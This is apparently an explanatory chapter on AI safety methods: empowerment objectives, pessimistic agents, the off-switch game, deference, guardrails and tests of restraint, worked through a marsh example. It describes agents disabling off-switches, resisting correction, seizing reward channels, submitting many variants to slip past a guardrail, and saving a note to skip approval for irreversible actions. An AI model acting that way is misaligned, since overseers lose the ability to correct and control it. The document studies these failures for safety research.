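The mutual information I(A; S) is the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces an observer's uncertainty about the later state. Empowerment is the maximum of this quantity over every way of choosing among the actions, so it measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it usually does.

If a family can turn their part of the marsh into a fishing ground, a rice field, a reed bed or a pond, and each choice always works, the four distinguishable outcomes give them log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the agent fences the family out, so that nothing they do affects the site, they have 0 bits. Unreliable control lowers the number of bits, so a family with two choices, each of which produces the other's result one time in ten, has about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

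An agent that maximised its own empowerment might well build the fence, to stop the families from interfering with its plans. Suppose the designers instead add β times the family's empowerment to the agent's task reward. If the fence adds 3 to the task reward and reduces the family's empowerment by 2 bits, the agent builds it only when β is below 1.5.

Some evidence suggests that people care about this quantity. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites studies in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high.

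### Counting what others can expect to gain

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, count other people's expected rewards instead of bits. Their agent finishes its task, and then others act in the world it has left behind. It receives its task reward with a weight of α₁, and at the end it also receives

γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(final state)

Each V is a possible value function, which gives the total reward someone could expect from that final state, and P(V) is its probability. The designers set α₁ and α₂, the "caring coefficients".

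In the earlier example, where the families had a 10 per cent chance of interfering with the agent's plans, fencing them out gained the agent 7.3. Suppose the families would gain 40 from the marsh this year if left free, and nothing if evicted. With α₁ at 1 and no discounting, the agent leaves them free if α₂ is above about 0.18. If the chance of interference is 30 per cent, α₂ must be above about 0.8. The more likely people are to interfere with the agent, the higher the weight α₂ must be to keep them safe from it.

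In one experiment, two agents each had to make a box in a factory with only one key. The first agent learned its behaviour, while the second followed a fixed routine.

| Weight on the second agent (α₂) | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
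| Above 1 | lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so a weight just above 1/90 on the second agent's reward is enough for the first to return it. Going second lowers the first agent's reward by another 8 and raises the second's by 8, so the first agent does that only if it values the second's reward more than its own.

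This objective rewards help as well as restraint, so it could lead the agent to rearrange the marsh for the families' benefit. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also give a more cautious version, which counts each person's prospects only up to their starting level. In their example, several agents want to play with a doll. Under the first version, the acting agent moves the doll closer to most of them. Under the cautious version, it leaves the doll where it is, because moving it would leave one of them worse off.

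They acknowledge that they don't explain how to obtain a realistic set of value functions, and that different people's rewards may be on very different scales. They also acknowledge that an agent that has to account for its damage only when it finishes may have a reason never to finish.

### Helping without knowing the goal

Theories about why machines would seek power also suggest a way to help people. If open options are useful for most goals, then giving somebody more options will probably help them, whatever they want. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained helpers on this principle. The helper maximises the discounted sum of another agent's future choice, which they measure in three ways:

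- the number of states the other agent can reach within n steps
- the entropy of its state after n steps, which also takes account of how likely each state is
- the entropy of its next action, which is the easiest to calculate

Suppose a family can reach four states, but one has a probability of 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each. The first measure gives 4, while the second gives about 0.24 bits, equivalent to only 1.2 equally likely states.

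In one of Franzmeyer and colleagues' test worlds, an agent can reach an apple only through a door that stays open while a helper stands on a switch. The helper doesn't know about the apple, but its goal is to give the other agent more choice, and opening the door gives that agent more places to go. Across three kinds of environment, such helpers did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better. In some cases, though, maximising the other agent's choice led to poor results.

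Their measures need only observations of how the world changes, whereas calculating another agent's empowerment requires a simulator and a list of that agent's possible actions. But entropy can be high because of chance rather than the agent's choices. If the river randomly puts the marsh in one of four states, the second measure gives the family 2 bits, although they control nothing.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, estimate the person's influence more directly. A neural network learns to score how well a later state fits with what came before it. The assistant's reward is

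(score given both actions) − (score given the assistant's action alone)

The assistant's reward is high when knowing what the person did makes the later state easier to predict. If the marsh floods whether or not the family opens a sluice, knowing what they did doesn't help predict the flood, so the assistant gets no reward.

### Long-term human power

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham want a measure of human power that refers to goals, allows for human error and covers more than one person. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), they tested an early version in a gridworld where a locked door blocked a simulated person's way. The robot's only reward was the person's power, and every open cell counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

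Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised version largely from axioms. For each goal g that a person might have, C(g) is the discounted probability that they would achieve it if they tried. Then

power of one person = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where ζ is above 1, so that reliable options count for more. With ζ at 2, a family that can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Suppose it can only choose between two coin tosses, each with a different pair of outcomes. It can then reach any of four outcomes with probability 1/2, but has only log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits.

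To combine the power of several people, they use

combined power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power of each person)

A higher ξ better protects those with the least power. Suppose ξ is 1 and two families have 1 bit each, so the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the agent takes away one family's last choice, that family's term rises to 1. The sum is then above 1 however much the other family gains, so the combined power falls.

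This protection weakens as the number of people grows. With three families, the agent can increase combined power by taking one family's last choice if it raises the other two above 2 bits each. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to k other people with 1 bit each can make up for the loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. To guarantee this for each family in a village of a hundred families, ξ has to be at least about 6.6, and for each person among eight billion, at least about 33. Heitzig and Potham accept that their aversion to inequality may look extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

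The full objective also covers later power and uncertain outcomes. Because the measure may omit something important, the robot doesn't always take the action with the highest score. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where the score Q is the long-term human power it expects after that action and β sets how strongly it favours higher scores. With β at 5, the robot is 32 times as likely to choose an action that scores one bit higher than another.

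That is a reasonable way to guard against errors in the measure, but a poor way to guard against irreversible acts. If the worse of the two actions is draining the marsh, and the robot faces the choice fifty times, it has about a 79 per cent chance of draining the marsh at some point.

### Options nobody wants

Empowerment counts every distinguishable outcome, including those that are useless to the person. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) constructs a case in which this causes an assistant to make a serious mistake. A person has four possible goals and three steps to act. The assistant can let the person pursue these goals, or block the goals and provide a board of seven switches that do nothing useful.

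With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each of three steps, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. Without it, the person can achieve any one of the four goals at any step, or do nothing, which gives 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore provides the board, and the person achieves none of the goals. In the same way, such an agent could take the marsh from the families and give them a panel of coloured lights.

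Empowerment also doesn't measure whether an action does what the person intended. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite Reddy and colleagues, who pointed out that randomly reassigning the keys on a control device doesn't change how much information passes from the user's commands to the next state. If the agent swaps the controls for two sluices, the families' empowerment stays the same, but they flood the field they meant to drain. A measure based on achieving goals does change when the controls are swapped.

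The researchers simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each to see what happens without useless options or swapped controls. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a quantity that rises with the person's ability to achieve goals. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

One weakness of measuring goals instead of outcomes is that somebody has to decide which goals count. If the list omits fishing, the agent can destroy the fishery without reducing anyone's measured power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot could exploit the choice of list, and they don't claim that any of the measures they study is a safe objective on its own.

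### Conflicts between people

An agent that protects one person's options may reduce another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's actions influenced later states less than they would have with an assistant that moved at random. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which this happened.

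| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts the assistant blocked the bystander's way. In one, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because the user didn't need that corner. This counts as disempowerment only because the baseline is an assistant that acts at random, which would sometimes have moved the box. An assistant that did nothing would also have left it there, so the choice of baseline matters here too.

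Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 layouts. The new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of these and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user's reward fell significantly. They note that nobody knows how much weight to give each person's empowerment, and that the assistant may not know what actions each bystander can take.

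The choice of weights can change the agent's behaviour a lot. In an example from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, the shortest path to an exit crosses a gardener's garden. The agent walks through the garden if it gives the gardener no weight, and goes round if it gives the gardener a weight of 1. With a weight of 10, it takes a penalty of 50 to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer path as well.

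### The model of the person

What people can do depends partly on what they know. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent could have in principle, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. If the families could save the marsh by going to court but don't know this, the objective measure includes an option they won't use. The subjective measure leaves that option out, but an agent could raise the families' subjective empowerment by installing a fake lever and telling them it controls the flood gate.

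Many practical systems also drop the max from the definition and measure the influence of what the person actually does, which Yang and colleagues call effective empowerment. If a family always fishes, an observer learns nothing new from seeing its action, so its effective empowerment is zero even though it could plant rice tomorrow. An agent with this objective has no reason to protect options that people rarely use.

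Heitzig and Potham avoid this by considering what the family would do under each possible goal, including goals it doesn't have now. The agent then needs a model of how people would pursue those goals and how often they would make mistakes, and that model can make the agent paternalistic.

For example, suppose a robot decides how many options to offer someone. A person with many options is more likely to pick the wrong one, so Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number is about

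(e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1)

where b measures how reliably the person chooses what serves their goal. With ζ at 2, a family with a b of 2 gets about six options, and one with a b of 1 gets two. They present this as an advantage over empowerment, which would favour as many options as possible. But the family with two options may have been perfectly able to handle six, and the robot has relied on its own estimate of their competence.

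The robot would also withhold the means of self-harm unless it thought the person would most probably not use them. It might give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them achieve more. It might also refuse to let people destroy it, because they would permanently lose its help.

Heitzig and Potham reply that such things happen only when they increase measured human power, so it isn't clear that they are undesirable. This reply holds only if the measure is right. To discourage deception, they also propose penalizing the robot for letting people's beliefs about one another diverge from its own model of those people. Designers could reduce dependence on the robot by making it assume a small chance that it will start to act at random or against people's power.

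In both papers, Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the approach and warn that training might produce a convenient but false model of people. If the agent's model wrongly predicts that the families would do just as well in a flat in town, this objective would not penalize evicting them either.

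## Build in caution by assuming the worst or asking first

Side-effect penalties and measures of other people's options protect only what the designers thought to measure. Designers can also make an agent allow for mistakes in its goal or in its beliefs about the world. Such an agent can judge each action by the worst result it still finds plausible. It can also let a person approve, correct or stop the action, an approach researchers call deference.

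### The lava tile

Being unsure about its goal does not by itself make an agent careful. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects it to encounter only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward for those and tests the robot on them. If the robot then encounters lava, which her reward leaves out, it may drive straight through if it takes the reward literally.

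Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants, not as a definition of it. They assume that a designer tends to write a reward that produces good behaviour, by her own true standard, in the places where she tests the robot. The probability that w is her true reward is then proportional to

P(w) × exp(k × value of the tested behaviour under w) / Z(w)

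P(w) is the probability the robot gave to w beforehand, and k is larger the better Alice is at designing rewards. Z(w) corrects for how well the other rewards she could have written would have done under w. The tests contained no lava, so they give the robot no evidence about whether Alice would hate lava, like it or be indifferent to it.

An agent that maximises expected reward ignores this kind of uncertainty if it can't learn more, because averaging over many possible rewards leads to the same plan as using the average reward. Suppose the paperclip agent's designers have tested it only on gravel and concrete, and it now has to lay a water pipe. Going round the marsh is worth 8 to them. Going through it is worth 10 + m, where m is the value they would put on the change to the marsh. The agent thinks m is equally likely to be −30, 0 or +30. The expected value of going through is therefore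 10, so the agent digs up the marsh, just as it would if it were certain they didn't care.

Under a risk-averse rule, the robot instead draws a sample of possible rewards, scores each plan by the reward that makes it look worst, and picks the plan with the best score. Going through the marsh could be worth −20, while going round is worth 8 whatever m is, so the robot goes round.

In the experiments, the training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. Robots that used the risk-averse rule entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. This held even when the robot had no lava sensor and saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers. The task was much harder when a classifier first labelled each square as one of the familiar types, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

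The rule also needs a reference point that scores 0. If the designers score every plan relative to going round the marsh, going through scores −28, 2 or 32, and the agent goes round because the worst of these is below 0. If they score every plan relative to going through, going round scores 28, −2 or −32, and the same rule sends the agent through the marsh. Assuming the worst therefore protects the marsh only if the designers have already chosen a plan that avoids it as the reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points and got the best results with the robot's average behaviour in training, which they attributed to the similarity between the training and test maps.

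They also point out that a risk-averse robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, and they expect that robots will need to ask the designer further questions. The agent, for example, goes round the marsh even if the designers would have been glad to lose it, perhaps because it breeds malarial mosquitoes. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines questions to the designer with a penalty on outcomes whose reward varies widely across the remaining possibilities. The variance of m is 600, so the agent goes round the marsh if the penalty is more than 1/300 per unit of variance. If the designers' answers reduce the variance, the penalty falls too.

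### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies worst-case reasoning to the agent's whole picture of the world. The agent has a mentor, which may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent starts with probabilities for how the mentor behaves and for a very large set of world-models, each of which predicts the agent's observations and rewards. At each step, the agent does the following.

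1. It updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule.
2. It takes the most probable world-models, in order, until together they have a probability above β, the level of pessimism.
3. For each policy, it works out the expected reward in each of these models and keeps the lowest figure. It then picks the policy whose lowest figure is highest.
4. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and works out how well the mentor would do in that world. If this beats its own worst-case figure by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the agent's worst-case figure is 0.

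For the wetland, suppose the agent has four world-models and scores long-run reward between 0 and 1.

| World-model | Probability | Clear the marsh | Keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marsh has no use | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| It cleans the factory's water | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| It holds back small floods | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Clearing it ruins the factory for good | 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 |

On average, clearing is worth about 0.72. With β at 0.9, the agent considers only the first three models, in which clearing is worth at least 0.6, so it prefers to clear. With β at 0.99, it must also consider the fourth, in which clearing is worth 0, so it prefers to keep the marsh. Suppose it then draws a world and a mentor that would together earn 0.8, which is 0.3 more than its value for keeping the marsh. It asks the mentor if this gap exceeds a random margin. If the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere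 between 0 and 2, the agent asks 15 per cent of the time.

### The theorem on unprecedented events

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to make something happen. For an event that has not happened before, the probability that the agent ever causes it without the mentor is at most

(1 − β)/(c × w)

where w is the probability the agent first gave to the true world-model. To understand c, imagine a second world that is just like the true one, except that all reward stops for ever once the event occurs. The agent's initial probability for this second world is c times w.

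Until the event happens, both worlds produce the same evidence, so the agent can't rule out the second one. If β is high enough, the second world stays in the set the agent considers, and any policy that causes the event is worth 0 in that world. The agent therefore chooses another policy, or hands over to the mentor if every policy is worth 0.

The designers don't have to describe the event in advance. They need only a limit on how hard it is to compute whether the event has occurred, and the theorem then covers draining the marsh, evicting the families and disasters that nobody has thought of. This deals with the agent's unawareness by giving it a set of models so large that nothing relevant is missing. A related result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never do anything the mentor would never do. If the mentor would never evict the families, the agent probably won't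 either, even though it has no measure of their options.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 1 per cent and c is one in a thousand, keeping the risk below 1 per cent requires a β above 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the agent starts out assigning the true world a much higher probability. If that raised w to 50 per cent, a β of 0.999995 would be enough.

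The theorem also applies equally to good and bad events, so the agent is as unwilling to cure a disease for the first time as to cause an epidemic. And it covers events that the agent's action causes immediately. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), Cohen explains that "taking an action that will probably drain the marsh later" can also count as an event. But that event may be harder to compute than the draining itself, and more complex events need a higher β.

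Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability that it asks the mentor falls to 0. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of 1/2. At any level of pessimism, the agent ends up choosing the larger reward more than half the time. Unlike the agents in the curiosity theorem, which eventually try everything, this agent leaves risky experiments to the mentor.

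### Does pessimism end in paralysis?

A worst-case rule may leave an agent unable to act, like Grant and Quiggin's strong rule, which can exclude every option. If every policy has a worst case of 0, a worst-case rule can't choose between them. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 study by Gaskett, which found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

Their agent asks the mentor in this situation instead of freezing. For this to happen only a finite number of times, the designers must always give the agent a reward slightly above 0. The agent will still consider a reward of 0 possible, but it will never receive one.

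This answers the objection about paralysis but makes the mentor responsible for the marsh. The agent is no more careful than the person it asks, and a mentor who sees no use for wetlands may drain this one. Still, the mentor's task is easier than checking an agent's plans, because the mentor only has to act safely, while a checker may miss the danger in a plan no person would devise.

The agent may also be of little use. In michaelcohen's own assessment, an agent pessimistic enough for people to be confident in its safety might never become much better than a human. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, comments under the post that such an agent may end up always deferring. Cohen and Hutter give a more hopeful argument in the paper. They tentatively suggest that people "very often" fail to notice patterns that, on the evidence they have, are 99 per cent likely to be real. A 99 per cent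 pessimistic agent could use those patterns, but the theorem required much more pessimism in the example above.

Moderate pessimism may still help with some dangers. An agent might be unsure whether its reward depends on how satisfied the operators are or on which keys somebody presses on a certain keyboard. An ordinary agent that took the keyboard theory seriously could gain by seizing the keyboard. A pessimistic agent would consider both theories and expect the seizure to displease the operators, so it would give the plan a low worst-case value. Cohen and Hutter present this only as an informal argument.

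All of these results assume that the agent's sets contain the true world-model and the mentor's true policy, and that the agent can do the calculations, which nobody can do for a realistic set of models. Cohen suggests approximating the worst case with an adversary, a second program that searches for a simple theory that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad. He doesn't know whether the safety results would still hold with such an approximation.

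### The off-switch game

A pessimistic agent asks for help because it assumes the worst. An agent that only maximises expected value can also have a reason to ask, if it is unsure what people want and their answer would help it find out. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a robot and a person. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is. It can carry out a plan without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide.

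Suppose the designers rebuild the paperclip agent so that it aims at whatever the factory's owners want. It thinks that draining the marsh is worth +10 to them with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Its choices are worth

- acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- stopping: 0
- letting an informed owner decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The owner approves the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the agent asks and has no reason to disable its off-switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always decides correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the agent thinks the plan could be good or bad. The result depends on the link between the person's decision and the plan's worth. If lightning were as likely to stop a good plan as a bad one, the agent would gain nothing by staying exposed to it.

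The advantage disappears as the agent becomes certain. The last column of the table gives the owner's highest error rate at which the agent still asks, assuming the owner is equally likely to misjudge good and bad plans.

| Probability that the plan is good | Acting | Asking an owner who is always right | Gain over the best alternative | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
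| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

An agent that is certain of the owners' wishes therefore bypasses anyone who might make a mistake. Sometimes it should. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off-switch. When the agent's beliefs about the plan's worth follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

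gain from asking = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × probability of being overruled

Responsiveness is how much more likely, on average, the person becomes to approve the plan as its worth rises. A toddler's responsiveness is close to zero, and the car has little doubt that it should drive to school, so asking the toddler has almost no value.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that learns from signals what the person wants. If the person is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain what they want. But designers can't simply make the agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent that is less confident than its evidence warrants becomes ineffective, and that the problem gets worse the more actions it can choose from.

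*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives further reasons why an agent might not ask, one of which is that it may mishear the answer. In one example, a robot is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and it thinks the booking's value is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if the robot always understands her answer. If it mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, it does better not to ask. Neth also argues that a sensible agent will allow for some chance that it will update its beliefs incorrectly, and that such an agent can sometimes do better by refusing free information.

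Deference also protects only the people the agent defers to. If draining the marsh benefits the owners by 10 and harms the fishing families by 40, a well-informed owner who cares only about the factory will still approve it.

### Fully updated deference

The agent in the game asks because the owner's answer is its only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources, the agent might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide. Suppose the agent could discover what the owners want by studying their letters and accounts, which lowers its payoff by 1. Studying is then worth 6 − 1 = 5, while asking an owner who is wrong 10 per cent of the time is worth 4.6, so the agent disables the switch and studies.

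This is the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) traces it to a dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley. Once the agent has learned all it can about people's wishes, it has no further reason to let them correct it. If it expects to reach that point, it has a reason to avoid shutdown now.

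Defenders of the approach can reply that people won't need the switch if the agent has correctly learned what they want, but it can learn this only if the true goal was among the possibilities its designers gave it. Suppose the owners also care about the fish, but the agent considers only that they might want more paperclips or more staples. However much it studies them, it never considers the fish, and when they try to stop it from draining the marsh, it concludes that they are making a mistake. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes cases in which an error in the robot's model of the reward makes it ignore a shutdown command. To avoid all such cases, the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is far too much to compute.

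The designers could try to make the agent believe that it can never learn what people want, but then it would learn nothing from their answers and have no reason to ask. The dispute therefore depends on whether anyone can write down a set of possible goals that includes the right one. If nobody can, the agent may resist correction in just the cases where people most need to correct it.

Another approach doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about its goal. *Human Control* (2023) describes giving the agent a compensating reward when people tell it to shut down, so that it loses nothing by obeying. If draining the marsh is worth 10 to the agent and stopping is worth 0, the compensation is 10. This is meant to remove the agent's reason to interfere with the shutdown instruction, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to keep the switch working.

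### A guardrail without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose taking the judgement about harm away from the agent. They want to build a system called Scientist AI that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system could help scientists directly. It could also act as a guardrail for an agent, estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause various harms and allowing the action only if the risk is within limits that people have set.

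Suppose the paperclip agent proposes to drain the marsh, and the guardrail considers the risk of flooding the village. A theory with a probability of 90 per cent puts this risk at 0.1 per cent, and another with a probability of 10 per cent puts it at 30 per cent. The overall risk is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.031

or about 3 per cent. If people have set a limit of 1 per cent, the guardrail blocks the plan, however many paperclips it would produce. With a limit of 5 per cent, it allows the plan, whereas a pessimistic agent that took both theories seriously would act as if the risk were 30 per cent.

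Such a guardrail wouldn't need the marsh or have options of its own to protect, so it would have no reason to fence out the families. Bengio and colleagues recognise that agency might still emerge, for example if the system's predictions influenced the events it was predicting. To prevent this, they would set its training objective independently of its effects on the world and have it make predictions about an imaginary world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. They expect more computing power to bring its estimates closer to the correct probabilities, making it safer.

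This is a research plan. The guardrail would protect the fishery only if people had listed its loss as a harm. The agent may also search for plans that the guardrail misjudges. If the guardrail mistakenly passes 1 per cent of harmful plans and the agent can submit 100 versions of one, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63 per cent, assuming the guardrail's errors are independent. The designers would have to limit the number of attempts or treat a series of similar proposals as a warning.

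### Humble superintelligence

Schwitzgebel would put more of the caution into the agent's character. In *Humble Superintelligence*, he compares a humble AI to a philosophy professor who knows far more about Kant than her students but accepts that one of them may be right about a passage. To stay humble, an AI with no human equals could imagine another superintelligence that disagrees with it. A cautious AI would test an action on a small scale, then wait to see how people react, even if it was fairly sure the action was for the best. A multilateral AI would seek support from people and differently designed AIs before it acted, without manipulating them.

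His main argument for this concerns agents that each do whatever they calculate to be best. If one agent is enough to carry out an action, a single dissenter can do it even when 99 per cent of the others oppose it. Suppose ten agents could each drain the marsh, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it should. The chance that at least one of them drains it is about 40 per cent. If six of the ten must agree first, the chance that the marsh is drained falls to about three in a million. But agents trained in much the same way may all make the same mistake, which is a good reason to include AIs of different designs.

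Schwitzgebel also argues that a world with several superintelligences would remain hard to predict. An AI might have to reproduce all of another AI's reasoning to foresee what it will do, and neither can do this in time if both are thinking at full capacity. This supports the premise that even very capable agents have limited foresight, at least while they have rivals.

Schwitzgebel cites Daoism and Edmund Burke's preference for gradual change as precedents. A Daoist superintelligence might value people as a nature lover values wild animals, and let them be. One reader, Jared Harris, objected that such an AI might come to preserve natural beauty against the wishes of less powerful people, or to manage them invisibly. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree.

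### What each approach needs from designers

Schwitzgebel thinks designers could probably make an AI humble, but he doesn't give a method for training one or for checking that its humility is genuine. The other proposals are more specific about how they would work, but each depends on something designers may be unable to supply.

| Approach | What the designers must supply | How the agent may still destroy the marsh |
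|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse planning | a set of possible goals that includes roughly the right one, and a suitable zero point | the zero point makes draining the default |
| Pessimistic agent | a safe mentor, a set of models that includes the true world, and a workable approximation | the mentor drains the marsh first |
| Deference | a set of possible goals that includes the right one, and people who usually judge well | the agent becomes certain of the wrong goal |
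| Guardrail without goals | reliable probabilities, a list of harms with limits, and control over what the agent can do | nobody has listed the harm |
| Humble superintelligence | a way to train the attitudes, and a choice of whose approval counts | everyone it consults wants the land |

Assuming the worst can conflict with asking first. Neth points out that agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes sometimes avoid information, because it might mislead them. Suppose a flood will come with probability 0.6. Draining the marsh is worth +10 if the flood comes and −20 if it doesn't, while leaving the marsh alone is worth −30 if the flood comes and 0 if it doesn't. Asking an owner who is wrong 10 per cent of the time is worth 2.8 on average, compared with −2 for draining at once. But if the owner wrongly says no, the result is −30, while the worst result of draining at once is −20. An agent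 that judged each choice by its worst outcome would therefore drain the marsh without asking. Cohen and Hutter's rule avoids this because the agent decides whether to ask in a separate step, where it estimates how well the mentor would do in a randomly drawn world rather than in the worst one.

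## Test whether an agent avoids irreversible harm

An owner who sees the paperclip agent leave the marsh alone can't tell why it did so. The agent may have calculated that waiting is worth 123 and clearing only 100, or it may be obeying an instruction never to clear land without permission. The reason matters once circumstances change. An agent that did the calculation will clear the marsh if it can store most of what it might want from it using few resources, while one that obeys the instruction will clear it as soon as someone gives permission.

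### Four versions of one task

A tester can tell these agents apart by setting the same task in four versions that differ only in whether the agent can undo the harmful step and whether it knows the consequences. For an agent that works with software, one example of an irreversible step is deleting the only copy of some data (*Revisable by Design*, 2026).

For the marsh, suppose the agent can restore a cleared site for 20 in the reversible versions and can't restore it in the others. In the "known" versions, a survey has already shown that the marsh has no use. In the "unknown" versions, the marsh has a 30 per cent chance of being useful, and the agent will find out within the year.

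| Version | Clearing now | Waiting | What the calculating agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, known | 100 | 90 | clears |
| Reversible, unknown | 127 | 123 | clears |
| Irreversible, known | 100 | 90 | clears |
| Irreversible, unknown | 100 | 123 | waits |

An agent whose caution comes from limited foresight therefore holds back in only one version. The tester can return to that version and add a backup or a way to ask, either of which reduces the payoff only slightly. If making a record reduces the payoff by 2 and preserves 90 per cent of the marsh's later value, recording and then clearing is worth 152, so the calculating agent records and clears. If an owner knows whether the marsh is useful and asking reduces the payoff by 1, asking is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 200 − 1 = 129, so the agent asks.

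The owner's reply also matters. An owner who says "The marsh has no use" informs the agent but doesn't permit it to act, while one who knows nothing about marshes and says "Go ahead" gives only permission. The last three columns of the next table cover the irreversible, unknown version.

| Explanation of the restraint | Versions in which the agent holds back | Given a cheap backup | Told the marsh has no use | Told to go ahead |
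|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution from limited foresight | irreversible and unknown only | records, then clears | clears | still waits |
| Rule against clearing without permission | all four | still holds back | still holds back | clears |
| Rule against irreversible acts | both irreversible ones | clears only if it counts the record as a remedy | still holds back | still holds back |
| Habit of stopping when unsure | both unknown ones | still holds back | clears | still holds back |

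An agent with no caution clears the marsh in every version.

An agent following a more detailed rule, such as "do nothing irreversible unless you know the consequences", would behave the same in all four versions as an agent that calculates whether caution is worthwhile. The tester can tell the two agents apart by changing the numbers. The calculating agent clears the marsh if it will learn nothing by waiting, or if the chance of a use falls to 5 per cent. The rule-following agent still holds back, because the rule doesn't depend on either factor.

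The agent must also be able to do the task. If it fails to clear the marsh even in the reversible, known version, its apparent restraint in the other versions may be incompetence. Testers should also erase anything the agent has saved from earlier runs. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user told an agent not to check with him before deleting one file. The agent saved a note telling itself not to seek approval in future, "even for irreversible actions", so any later run would partly have tested the effect of that note.

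### How many runs are enough

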